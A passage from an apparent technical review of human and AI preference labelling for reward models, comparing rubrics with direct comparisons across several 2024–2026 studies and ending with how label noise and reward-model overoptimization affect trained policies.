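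The researchers also took golden questions from the calibration set, made them 5% of each batch, and retrained anyone who scored below 80% on them. Each rater made over 1,000 judgements on average, including about 50 on golden questions. If the calibration set held only the 20 practice pairs, raters had already seen every golden question, and some would have come up several times. Raters who remembered the right answers could pass without reading the reports.

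Two raters agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's correction for chance to more than two raters, was 0.428. Agreement was highest on law (0.503) and lowest on the arts (0.348).

Lv and colleagues treat the raters' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model that predicts these labels, and conclude that their 65.7% is close to the best achievable. That doesn't follow, because the model has to predict the majority vote of three raters, which is usually more reliable than one rater's judgment. If every pair were equally hard, 71.4% agreement would mean that each rater picks the worse report on 17% of pairs. A model that always picked the better report would then match the majority on 92% of pairs. The limit is 71.4% only if every pair is either a clear case or one on which raters choose at random. The real limit is probably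 between these figures, so the remaining errors may come from the model rather than from ambiguous pairs.

### Guidelines that settle disputes

In *Cheems*, a project on Chinese reward models, raters score each answer from 0 to 5 on harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness, using a description of every level. A 3 means the user can adopt part of the answer after some changes, and a 5 means it needs no changes. When answers have the same score, raters compare them by overall preference, without detailed criteria. Raters also mark the faulty passages so that the developer can see what they objected to.

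Two of the 29 raters label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. When they differ, they discuss the case using the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". If they still disagree, the case is escalated through several levels, the last being the algorithm developers. Two further teams each review 30% of the labels, and a later reviewer can reject what an earlier one approved.

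Even with this procedure, about a fifth of the raters' results conflicted with the final rankings, from which *Cheems* had removed cycles. Raters also tended to favour the longer answer when the lengths differed moderately, and the shorter one when they differed a lot. They may have been reasonably rewarding detail and penalising padding, or they may have had a habit that the guidelines failed to correct.

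For *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people with legal training wrote a rubric for each prompt before any preferences were collected, basing the criteria on a reference answer. An AI model then scored candidate answers against the criteria, except on a few tasks that a formula could score, such as predicting a prison sentence. The researchers selected pairs with a clear gap in score, and a law student judged which answer was better. They kept only the 1,331 pairs where the student and the automatic score agreed.

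One prompt is about what a government office should do when a company doesn't pay a fine. Under the rubric, an answer must include a written demand, an additional charge of 3% a day up to the amount of the original fine, and an application to a court within three months. The winning answer gives the rate and the cap. The losing answer is neatly arranged in three steps but gives the charge only as an unspecified proportion of the fine. A rater without legal training could easily have preferred it.

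The students can depart from the rubric if one answer contains a serious professional error, and they can report criteria that seem wrong. They may use an AI model to understand a long prompt but not to judge the answers. But on long writing tasks, they see the AI scorer's explanation of each answer's score, which largely reveals which answer it scored higher.

### When the procedure produces the agreement

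In the finished legal dataset, human and automatic judgements agree on every pair because the researchers removed the pairs where the two differed. In a separate, more informative check on 5% of the pairs, two people agreed with each other 79% of the time, and people agreed with the automatic scores 80% of the time.

Removing the pairs on which the student and the AI scorer disagree helps more if their mistakes are independent. If they are, and both judges err equally often, 80% agreement implies that each is wrong on 11% of pairs, and 98% of the remaining labels are right. But both use the same rubric. If it omits a valid legal argument, both may mark down the answer that uses it, in which case the filter keeps the wrong label.

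Two students agreed 96% of the time on the writing tasks, where they saw the AI's reasons, and 65% of the time on the analysis tasks, where they didn't. The reasons may have helped students find mistakes in long documents, or may have led them to the same conclusion, and either would produce high agreement.

In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), raters write the criteria themselves. For the egg prompt, one criterion might be "gives the time immediately", which favours A, and another "covers unusual conditions", which favours B. Raters record a winner or a tie on each criterion. The reward model receives the criterion along with the answers, so two people with different tastes no longer give it contradictory labels.

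The researchers removed 38% of their samples, 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific and 15% because raters couldn't agree. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, which they describe as substantial agreement. Removing disputed samples raises agreement scores even if raters' judgment doesn't improve. If Lv and colleagues had dropped a fifth of their pairs, all with split votes, unanimous pairs would have risen from 58% to 72% of the data and kappa from 0.43 to about 0.63.

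Leaving out questions without a clear answer is reasonable for a test of reward models, but it means that 0.701 doesn't measure how well people agree on such questions in general. The three raters were also doctoral students who co-wrote the paper, so they probably understood the criteria in similar ways.

Discussion has a similar effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, asked pairs of experts to rank images that AI models had edited on request, and required each pair to talk until they agreed. To test whether discussion helped, the researchers compared four experts working alone with four pairs discussing the same images.

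| Quality judged | All four single experts agreed | All four pairs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the request | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Left the rest of the image unchanged | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

This is better evidence, because it compares pairs that reached their decisions separately. If partners had settled disputes by tossing a coin, a pair would have made as many random errors as one person, and the right-hand column would have been no higher. Luo and colleagues suggest that partners notice small distortions that one person misses, which fits the large gain in the second row. But discussion may also favour whatever is easiest to point out. For that same bad reason, every pair could give more weight to a visible smudge than to a vague sense that the lighting is wrong.

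They also report that single pairs matched the majority vote 97% to 99.6% of the time, and they treat the vote as a stand-in for the truth. But the vote includes the pair's own judgement, which raises the agreement rate. If four people each chose between two answers by tossing a coin, they would match their own majority 80% of the time on average, excluding ties.

### More accurate or only more alike?

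Suppose answer B now gives a time of eleven minutes, which produces a hard yolk, so A is clearly better. Without a rubric, 70% of raters choose A, and two raters agree 58% of the time. When a rubric has raters check the time, 90% choose A. When it instead rewards coverage of size, altitude and freshness, only 10% do. Agreement rises to 82% under both rubrics.

To test whether a rubric makes raters more accurate, a developer needs golden questions, whose correct answers are known without using the rubric. For example, somebody may have planted an error in a response or checked the answer by experiment. The developer can then give the rubric to a random half of the raters and compare how often each group is right. Detecting a rise from 75% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of missing a real rise, takes about 340 judgements in each group. The test needs more judgements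 if they come from only a few raters, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar.

Some of these pairs should be ones where the rubric favors the wrong answer. For example, the correct answer might use a method that the rubric's writer didn't think of, while the wrong one mentions every listed point. If accuracy improves on ordinary pairs but falls on pairs like this, raters are checking for the listed points instead of judging the answer.

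Many preferences have no answer that can be established in this way. For these, the developer can ask two experts to write rubrics independently and give each rubric to a different group of raters. If agreement rises within each group but not between them, each rubric has only made its own users' judgments more alike. If agreement between the groups rises too, the raters are probably responding to something in the answers, although the two experts may share a blind spot.

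The standard used to test a rubric has to be independent of it, which is easy to get wrong. Huang and colleagues found that AI judges did better when they could read the reference answers. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, matched the labels 91.8% of the time with the answers and 86.9% without them. But the labels came from rubrics based on those same answers, so part of the gain may reflect this shared source rather than better legal judgement. When the judges wrote their own rubrics, the results were mixed, and Kimi K2.5's agreement with the labels fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. JudgmentBench and similar experiments compare rubrics with direct choices for human raters.

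### What raters are for

Whether a rubric should make raters' answers more alike depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' standard to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something the designers don't know. Under *authority*, raters have a right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

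A rubric has the most power when raters are extending the designers' own preferences to new examples. If a company wants a neutral tone, its rubric can define neutral and set a penalty for exclamation marks, which raters must apply even if they like them. Testing raters against the designers' own labels makes sense here. Ouyang and colleagues worked roughly this way at OpenAI in 2022. They said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

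When raters supply evidence about a fact, a rubric can specify what they examine but shouldn't set their conclusion. For an answer about a drug dose, it might require a pharmacist to check the patient's weight and a current reference work. If the rubric also states the dose and its designers got it wrong, the pharmacist can no longer correct them. High agreement about a fact is a good sign, provided the raters reached their views independently.

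Labels can also measure what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a quoted lyric offensive. The rubric may then define the question and the community, but if it listed offensive words, the labels would reflect that list instead of the opinion the developer wanted to measure. Coyne advises against judging these labels by how much raters agree or by whether they match the designers' own answers. If 60% of people find the lyric offensive, that percentage is the result, and a majority vote would discard it.

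The rubric is most limited when raters act as an authority. Coyne suggests this role for political questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election or refuse to answer. Designers can use the rubric to explain the options and how the company will use the decision, but they can't calibrate raters towards their own view or exclude those who dissent, because the decision gets its force from the raters' independence. A single rater has no such authority, but Coyne argues that a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decision.

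One objection is that raters answer to the company that hires them. Coyne replies that an organisation can create a body with power over it, as governments do with independent agencies. That is possible in principle, but none of the protocols above does anything like it. Experts with master's degrees, law students and paper authors may be good judges, but they don't represent the public.

Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles. Lv and colleagues want to learn how people weigh the qualities of a report, which calls for evidence. But they select raters who agree with their own labels and give them an order of priority, which is extension. Coyne allows one exception, when the designers themselves aim to track an outside standard. That could justify training raters to recognise whether a report answers the question. Training them to choose between a more useful report and a more complete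 one is harder to justify.

If instructions are vague and say only that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some raters will apply what they take to be company policy, others their own values, and others what they think most people believe. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain low agreement. A company can also mislead the public by crediting experts or ordinary people with labels that its own rubric largely determined, because they then appear to share responsibility that still belongs to the company.

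Coyne classes Sparrow's rules under evidence, because whether a reply breaks a rule seems to be a question of fact. This describes the raters' part well, but DeepMind chose the rules. Raters could report that Sparrow had given financial advice, but they had no say in whether it should. With any rubric, someone decides what counts and someone judges whether an answer has it, and these can be different people.

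Coyne therefore recommends collecting labels separately for each quality, with raters and instructions that suit it. In the egg example, a cook could check the time, the company could set the tone, and a sample of users could say how much detail they want. Somebody still has to decide how much a wrong time counts against a pleasant tone. Coyne treats this as another question where the developer must choose among the three roles, and a developer who simply writes the weights into the rubric has chosen extension.

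## Experiments that compare rubrics with direct choices

Instead of writing a rubric, a developer could ask an expert which of two answers is better. To learn which method gives better labels, researchers need raters to judge the same kind of material both ways, and a standard of quality independent of both methods. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with practising lawyers.

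### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty legal tasks

The tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. One task is to write a checklist for closing a stock purchase, and another is to write counterarguments to a brief. Each task has its own rubric, which legal experts wrote and other legal experts reviewed. The rubrics have 2 to 26 criteria each and deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

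The researchers had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels to get outputs of known quality. The prompt told the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level so that two lawyers would rarely read the same text.

For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level. On half the tasks, the lawyer scored the three outputs one at a time against the rubric. On the other half, the lawyer had to pick a winner from each of the three pairs. No lawyer judged the same task both ways. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

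| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level output | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons were more accurate on both measures and took about 40% as long. But the gap in accuracy was 0.76 on the first measure and only 0.13 on the second.

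### Why one gap is six times the other

The win rate counts single judgements. When a lawyer compared two outputs, the one from the higher level won 66.9% of the time. For rubrics, the output with the higher score won, and a tie counted as half a win.

To calculate the rank correlation for each task, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements into one order of the three levels, then compared it with the intended order. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

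Pooling judgments magnifies a small advantage in accuracy. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer has a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right 93% of the time. If that chance is 54.2%, the majority is right only 64% of the time, so pooling widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 29. Expressing the result as a correlation then roughly doubles the gap, because correlations run from −1 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1.

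Pooled direct choices put the higher level first on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on which two levels were compared. Pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues point out that adding more lawyers might not help, because averaging many rubric scores removes the lawyers' random errors but leaves the order that the rubric itself produces, which may not be the intended one.

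Rank correlation is the relevant measure for ranking a few AI systems with a large panel. For preference labels, the win rate is more relevant because developers usually buy one label per pair. The difference is still large under the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the better output a lead of 0.70 when labels are right 66.9% of the time and 0.17 when they are right 54.2% of the time.

The pooled result also shows that low inter-rater agreement alone is not a good reason to discard labels. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate expected from independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time, and the lawyers' pooled choices recovered nearly the whole order.

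### How much of the advantage is length?

When told to be excellent, Claude typically wrote outputs about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the output from the higher level was longer. A rater who always picked the longer output would therefore have beaten every lawyer's average by a wide margin.

To test how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the length difference reversed. They kept the excellent output and generated a longer version of the weaker one. For example, if the excellent output had 1,400 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 2,100. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

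Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and the rest, Q:

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original advantage above chance is associated with length. The remaining share has a wide range, from 6% to 57%. The split also assumes that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new versions differ from the old ones only in length.

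The second assumption is doubtful. A legal memo that grows from 700 words to 2,100 may contain more analysis, which would give the lawyers good reason to change their minds, but it may also contain more padding. The original comparisons don't settle the matter. If the lawyers simply preferred length, the longer output should have won more often when the difference in length was bigger, but it won 64% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences and 66% in the quarter with the largest.

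The numbers would also fit a habit like the one in the egg example. If 27% of choices went to the longer output regardless of content, and the other 73% favoured the excellent output 60% of the time, the excellent output would win close to 70% of comparisons before the reversal and 44% after it. A reward model trained on the original choices would learn that habit too.

The formula gives comparisons a win rate of 57.0% when length is balanced, slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics. These figures don't establish that the methods are about equally good, because the 57.0% comes from a selected set of pairs and the researchers reversed length only for comparisons. Rubric scores may also depend on length, since a longer memo has more chances to mention a point on the list.

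The experiment measures how well lawyers recover the quality level named in a prompt, which may not be the quality that a client would care about. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences between levels realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels a little over two thirds of the time. But the most experienced lawyers agreed with the assigned levels least. Those with 20 years or more chose the higher-level output in 56% of comparisons, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this difference may be due to chance. They may also have preferred shorter work or read less carefully.

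### Why the rubrics separated so little

The criteria mostly failed to distinguish the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubric scores varied widely, so the problem wasn't that every output got full marks. Removing the deductions also made little difference.

Suppose a memo earns a point for identifying the deadline for giving notice. If two memos give the date but only one explains what the client loses by missing it, both still get the point. The median rubric had 12 criteria, so with a tie rate of three quarters, two outputs differ on about three. Even those criteria weren't very informative. When an excellent and an intermediate output got different points on a criterion, the excellent one got more 57% of the time.

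In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, most often completeness. A list of points to cover works well for catching omissions but poorly for judging subtle arguments. Rubrics with criteria for nuance or partial credit for depth might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against the rubrics tested than against rubrics in general.

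In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers who used a rubric judged one output at a time, while those who saw two outputs side by side had no rubric. The result could therefore mean that side-by-side judgement helps, that these rubrics hurt, or both. *JudgmentBench* didn't test using a rubric to choose between two answers, as many annotation protocols do.

### A cycle check in the same data

Each lawyer who compared outputs judged all three pairs of the same three texts, which gives 510 complete triads in total. Yang and colleagues don't report how many triads were circular, but they released the individual choices, so other researchers could count them.

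Counting the circular triads would help to explain the 33% of choices that went against the intended order. If all of these were independent mistakes, about 0.33 × 0.67 = 22% of the triads should be circular, or roughly 113. If the lawyers consistently judged quality differently from the prompt, their choices would form a consistent order and the rate would be much lower. A low rate would not rule out a habit of choosing by length, because that habit also produces no cycles.

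### The same experts, with a rubric both times

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts each for flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Two days later, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. They had a written rubric available in both rounds, so the main difference was whether they scored paintings or chose between them.

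| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W (how alike five experts' rankings are, from 0 to 1) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between the rankings of two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

For the last two rows, Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's scores into choices, so a painting scored 4 beat one scored 3. Comparisons had the largest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception, and the smallest for colour. This would make sense if people find it hardest to use an absolute scale consistently when what they are judging is vague.

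Part of the gap may come from the coarse scale. An expert who sorts 50 paintings into five scores has to give many of them the same score, while a ranking built from hundreds of comparisons can separate nearly all of them. The comparisons may also have benefited from coming second, when the experts already knew the paintings. Most of these figures measure agreement, which would also rise if the experts shared a habit of judging. The closest thing to an independent check used three rough quality tiers that experts had settled by discussion. Comparisons put a painting from each tier in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for scores.

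Comparing took the experts about 108 hours in total and scoring about 7, whereas comparing was faster in the legal study. A single comparison was no slower than a single score, but each expert compared 612 pairs and scored only 50 paintings. Three legal outputs form only 3 pairs, while 50 paintings form 1,225. A preference label on two answers needs either one comparison or two scores, so comparing should usually take less time.

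A developer who wants to rank many items might do better to have several people score them than to have one person compare them. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts' scores took under an hour and a half and correlated 0.910 with the full panel's scores. The correlations aren't strictly comparable, because each uses its own method's panel as the standard, but the difference in time is large.

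Zhao and colleagues also ran both consistency checks on each expert. When experts saw a pair again after at least ten others, their two judgements matched 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, depending on the expert. The share of triads that broke transitivity ranged from 0.10% to 4.47%. Similar figures for individual people judging AI answers seem to be missing.

They also test the formula that links the two checks. If experts made independent random errors that were equally likely on every pair, the cycle rate would be half the rate of contradictions on repeats, or between 3.4% and 10.9%. The actual cycle rates are well below that, probably because the experts contradicted themselves mainly on paintings of similar quality, and reversing two neighbours in a ranking creates no cycle. Ties may also contribute, since changing from "tie" to a winner counts as a contradiction on a repeat but need not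 break transitivity. The highest error rate calculated from any expert's cycles is about 5%, compared with 12% when calculated from repeats.

### What teachers already knew

Education researchers compared rubrics with comparative judgement long before language models existed. Comparative judgement is based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 observation that people distinguish two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. In schools, several markers each see pairs of essays and choose the better essay overall in each pair. A statistical model then uses their choices to place the essays on a scale.

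Yang and colleagues review research that supports comparative judgement for complex work such as essays, where rubric marks can be unreliable. The research suggests that choosing is less demanding and can compare well on labour costs. Novices and experienced markers can also reach similar reliability with comparative judgement. Classroom rubrics are also prone to the halo effect, in which a marker's general impression of an essay influences the score for each criterion, so five scores may reflect little more than one opinion.

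Both rubrics and comparisons can produce high agreement between markers, so the same research doesn't show that rubrics are unreliable in general. Rubrics achieve this by narrowing what markers look at, while comparisons give markers an easier question.

Reliability figures for the two methods are also easy to misread, because reliability rises with the number of judgements behind each result. If one marker's scores have reliability r, the average of k markers has

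k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.5, the combined marks of four markers have a reliability of 0.8. An essay that appears in twenty comparisons should therefore get a more reliable place on the scale than an essay that one person marks with a rubric, even if the two methods are equally good. A fair test has to give both methods the same amount of marking time.

A few studies have used an outside standard. In mathematics education, researchers compared comparative judgement results with conventional examination marks. This is useful evidence where examinations measure the right thing, but examination marks are often themselves based on a rubric.

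### AI raters and detailed guidelines

Varying the instructions costs far less with AI raters. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score answers from 0 to 9 under six sets of instructions. They turned the scores into preference labels, trained a copy of the same small model on each set of labels by direct preference optimization, and tested the trained models on five benchmarks.

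| What the AI rater received | Average score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| One answer, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Two answers, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two answers, no guidelines, explanation required | 41.75 |
| Two answers, general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two answers, general guidelines, explanation required | 41.23 |
| Two answers, detailed guidelines, explanation required | 40.33 |

The model scored 34.03 before this training, and every set of labels raised its score. The simplest instructions raised it most. General guidelines led to almost the same score as the simplest instructions, and detailed ones led to a score about 0.9 points lower. He and colleagues suggest that a checklist narrows what the rater considers.

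*AIR* got better results when AI raters saw one answer at a time than when they saw two. This seems to contradict the legal study, where all eight AI raters recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by scoring them with a rubric. But the raters in *AIR* never chose directly between answers, because they scored each one even when they saw two. The single-answer method in *AIR* also used no rubric, unlike the scoring method in the legal study. The rubrics, rather than the scoring of single outputs, may have caused the poor results on the legal tasks, which would fit both findings. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, and *AIR* never tried detailed guidelines with a single answer.

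The finding about detail also depends on who wrote the guidelines. In *AIR*, language models wrote the detailed guidelines for each task, and a poor guideline may do worse than none for reasons unrelated to its length. The five methods with two answers also differ only slightly, by at most 1.4 points.

The legal study shows one way a sensible-looking rubric can mislead an AI rater. GPT-5.4 gave the intermediate, good and excellent outputs 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points on average, which is the right order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, which left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 and put the best outputs last. The rubrics deduct points for each occurrence of a fault, and a longer text has room for more faults. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent output above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions barely changed the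 lawyers' scores.

### Good rubrics, bad rubrics and none

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested AI raters that chose between two answers with and without a rubric. The researchers trained two raters from small language models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, and used test pairs in which the worse answer was more polished. For each pair, the untrained model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 graded each rubric from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (graded 4 or 5) and one poor one (graded 1 or 2).

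| Rubric | Accuracy, Tulu3 rater | Accuracy, Qwen3 rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A good rubric raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, and a poor one lowered it by 11 to 12. The average effect of a rubric was close to zero, so someone who tested only randomly picked rubrics would have wrongly concluded that the raters ignored them.

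The effect sizes need some caution because GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the correct answer from the incorrect one. A rubric could therefore earn a high grade because it favored the correct answer, in which case the table mainly shows that raters follow rubrics, whichever answer the rubrics favor. That finding is useful, but a developer writing a rubric for a new prompt has no answer key with which to grade it.

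Kawabata and Sugawara respond by training the rater to judge the rubric first and ignore it if it seems misleading. The ordinary Qwen3 rater was right about 73% of the time when nine in ten rubrics were good, and 52% when nine in ten were poor. The rater that could reject rubrics fell only from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu3 model sometimes rejected useful rubrics, and did slightly worse than the ordinary rater when most rubrics were good. Letting human raters report a criterion that seems wrong serves the same purpose, if they know enough to recognise one.

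Results from other work with AI raters are also mixed. In an example from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), a checklist brought two models' ratings closer to human judgements and moved a third model's ratings further away.

### Expert rubrics and model-written ones

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI raters choose between answers using rubrics written by experts and rubrics written by language models. The 1,147 pairs of answers are deliberately hard. In many, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the other, better formatted or more confident in tone. Reward models that gave each answer a single score were right only about half the time.

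Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions for each prompt without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite answer. The rubrics include requirements that the prompt only implies. A walking tour for elderly visitors, for instance, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user didn't ask for them. Two experts worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on.

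GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary AI judge, was right 40.2% of the time without a rubric. A rater can do worse than chance here because the researchers sought pairs in which the worse answer looks better. AI raters that wrote their own rubrics were right about 58% of the time, and the experts' rubrics beat model-written ones by about 27 points. Rubrics may help less on ordinary pairs, where appearance is less misleading.

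The gap fits what Kawabata and Sugawara found about good and poor rubrics. It is also firmer evidence than theirs, because experts who hadn't seen the answers couldn't write a rubric that pointed to the right one. But the gap was measured in AI raters. None of these experiments had people choose between two answers with and without a rubric, so they don't show how much a good rubric would improve human preference labels.

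## What wrong labels do to reward models and policies

Better labels cost money, so a developer needs to know how much harm wrong labels do. In real preference data, nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong, so researchers often use labels from a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human ones. They reverse a chosen share of these labels, train on the result, and judge the trained policy by the gold model's scores.

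### Flipping labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of preference noise on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. Their policy was T5-Large (770 million parameters) and their gold model was T5-XXL (11 billion). They trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. They therefore report only the policy's win rate, which is how often the gold model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's.

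In one experiment, the share of flipped preference labels rose in steps from 5% to 50%. Below 30%, a ten-point increase in flipped labels lowered the trained policy's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half the time with 45% of labels flipped, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made it worse than the starting model.

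A bound from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, helps to explain why the damage comes so late. They study a DPO loss that corrects for random flips and prove, for a simplified class of policies, that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

where ε is the flip rate, n the number of labels and d the number of parameters in the policy. To keep this bound constant as flips increase, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A dataset with labels to spare can absorb the first two factors but not the last two.

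Gao, Alon and Metzler also varied the kind of error. In one version every label had the same chance of flipping, in another close pairs flipped more often, and in a third they added random error to the gold model's scores. At the same flip rate, all three did similar harm. The result doesn't cover labelling habits that favour a feature such as length, because none of the three kinds of error did this.

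Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested six error rates from 5% to 38%, with most of the errors on close pairs, where human raters probably make most of theirs. They used 40,000 labels and six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning). They generated 500 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-n), instead of training a policy. They report the gold model's scores for these answers, not the reward models' accuracy.

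The scores fell as the error rate rose. Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, less quality was lost by using simple classifiers, which take one answer at a time and predict whether it won. The better training method therefore depends on the error rate, which the developer has to measure.

### Accuracy hides most of the damage

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the reward models themselves. The training data was HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 human-labeled preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic. Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

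With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It was still above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. But the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner. In Wu's fitted curves, the gap halved at 16% swaps for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma.

This is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, since random flips narrow the reward gap between two answers without changing which one scores higher. A flip rate of 19% halves the gap for a 90% preference, and a rate of 25% halves it for a 60% preference. A developer who monitors only accuracy will see almost no change until the gaps are nearly gone.

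To test the effect on answers, Wu had the language model Gemma-3n-E4B write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then took the answer each reward model scored highest. The gain over a random pick shrank as the share of swapped labels increased, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with 50% of labels swapped, gave its picks higher scores as it chose from more answers.

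Wu's gold model was the reward model trained on the original labels, which also contained errors. If a quarter of them were already wrong, swapping 30% of the labels at random would leave 40% wrong. The experiment may therefore understate how much labelling error it takes to do a given amount of harm.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced labels with arbitrary ones, which does less harm than reversing them because some arbitrary labels are correct by chance. The reward model scored 0.804 on the RewardBench test set with 25% arbitrary labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%. Scores fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult conversations.

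### How training finds the answers a reward model overrates

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. Over many ordinary answers the errors cancel out, but training steers the policy towards answers with high scores. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the highest-scoring answers tend to be both good and overrated.

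For example, suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 answers then has an average score of 2.18, half of which (1.09) is quality. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.58, of which 2.29 is quality. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 10 roughly doubles the amount by which the score overstates quality, but also roughly doubles the quality itself.

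Independent error like this makes a policy worse than its score suggests, but not worse than it was before. Overoptimization is more serious because quality falls while the score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest that this happens mainly when the policy moves away from the kind of answer the reward model saw in training. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. An answer about boiling an egg would then score higher for explaining when to start timing, which is useful, but also for adding a ninth paragraph about altitude, which isn't.

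They measured the effect at OpenAI with GPT-3 models. A 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs without any flips, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from about 90,000 of those labels. The researchers then tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, the gains in gold score followed

R_best-of-n(d) = d(α − βd)

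R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the formula to results with at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

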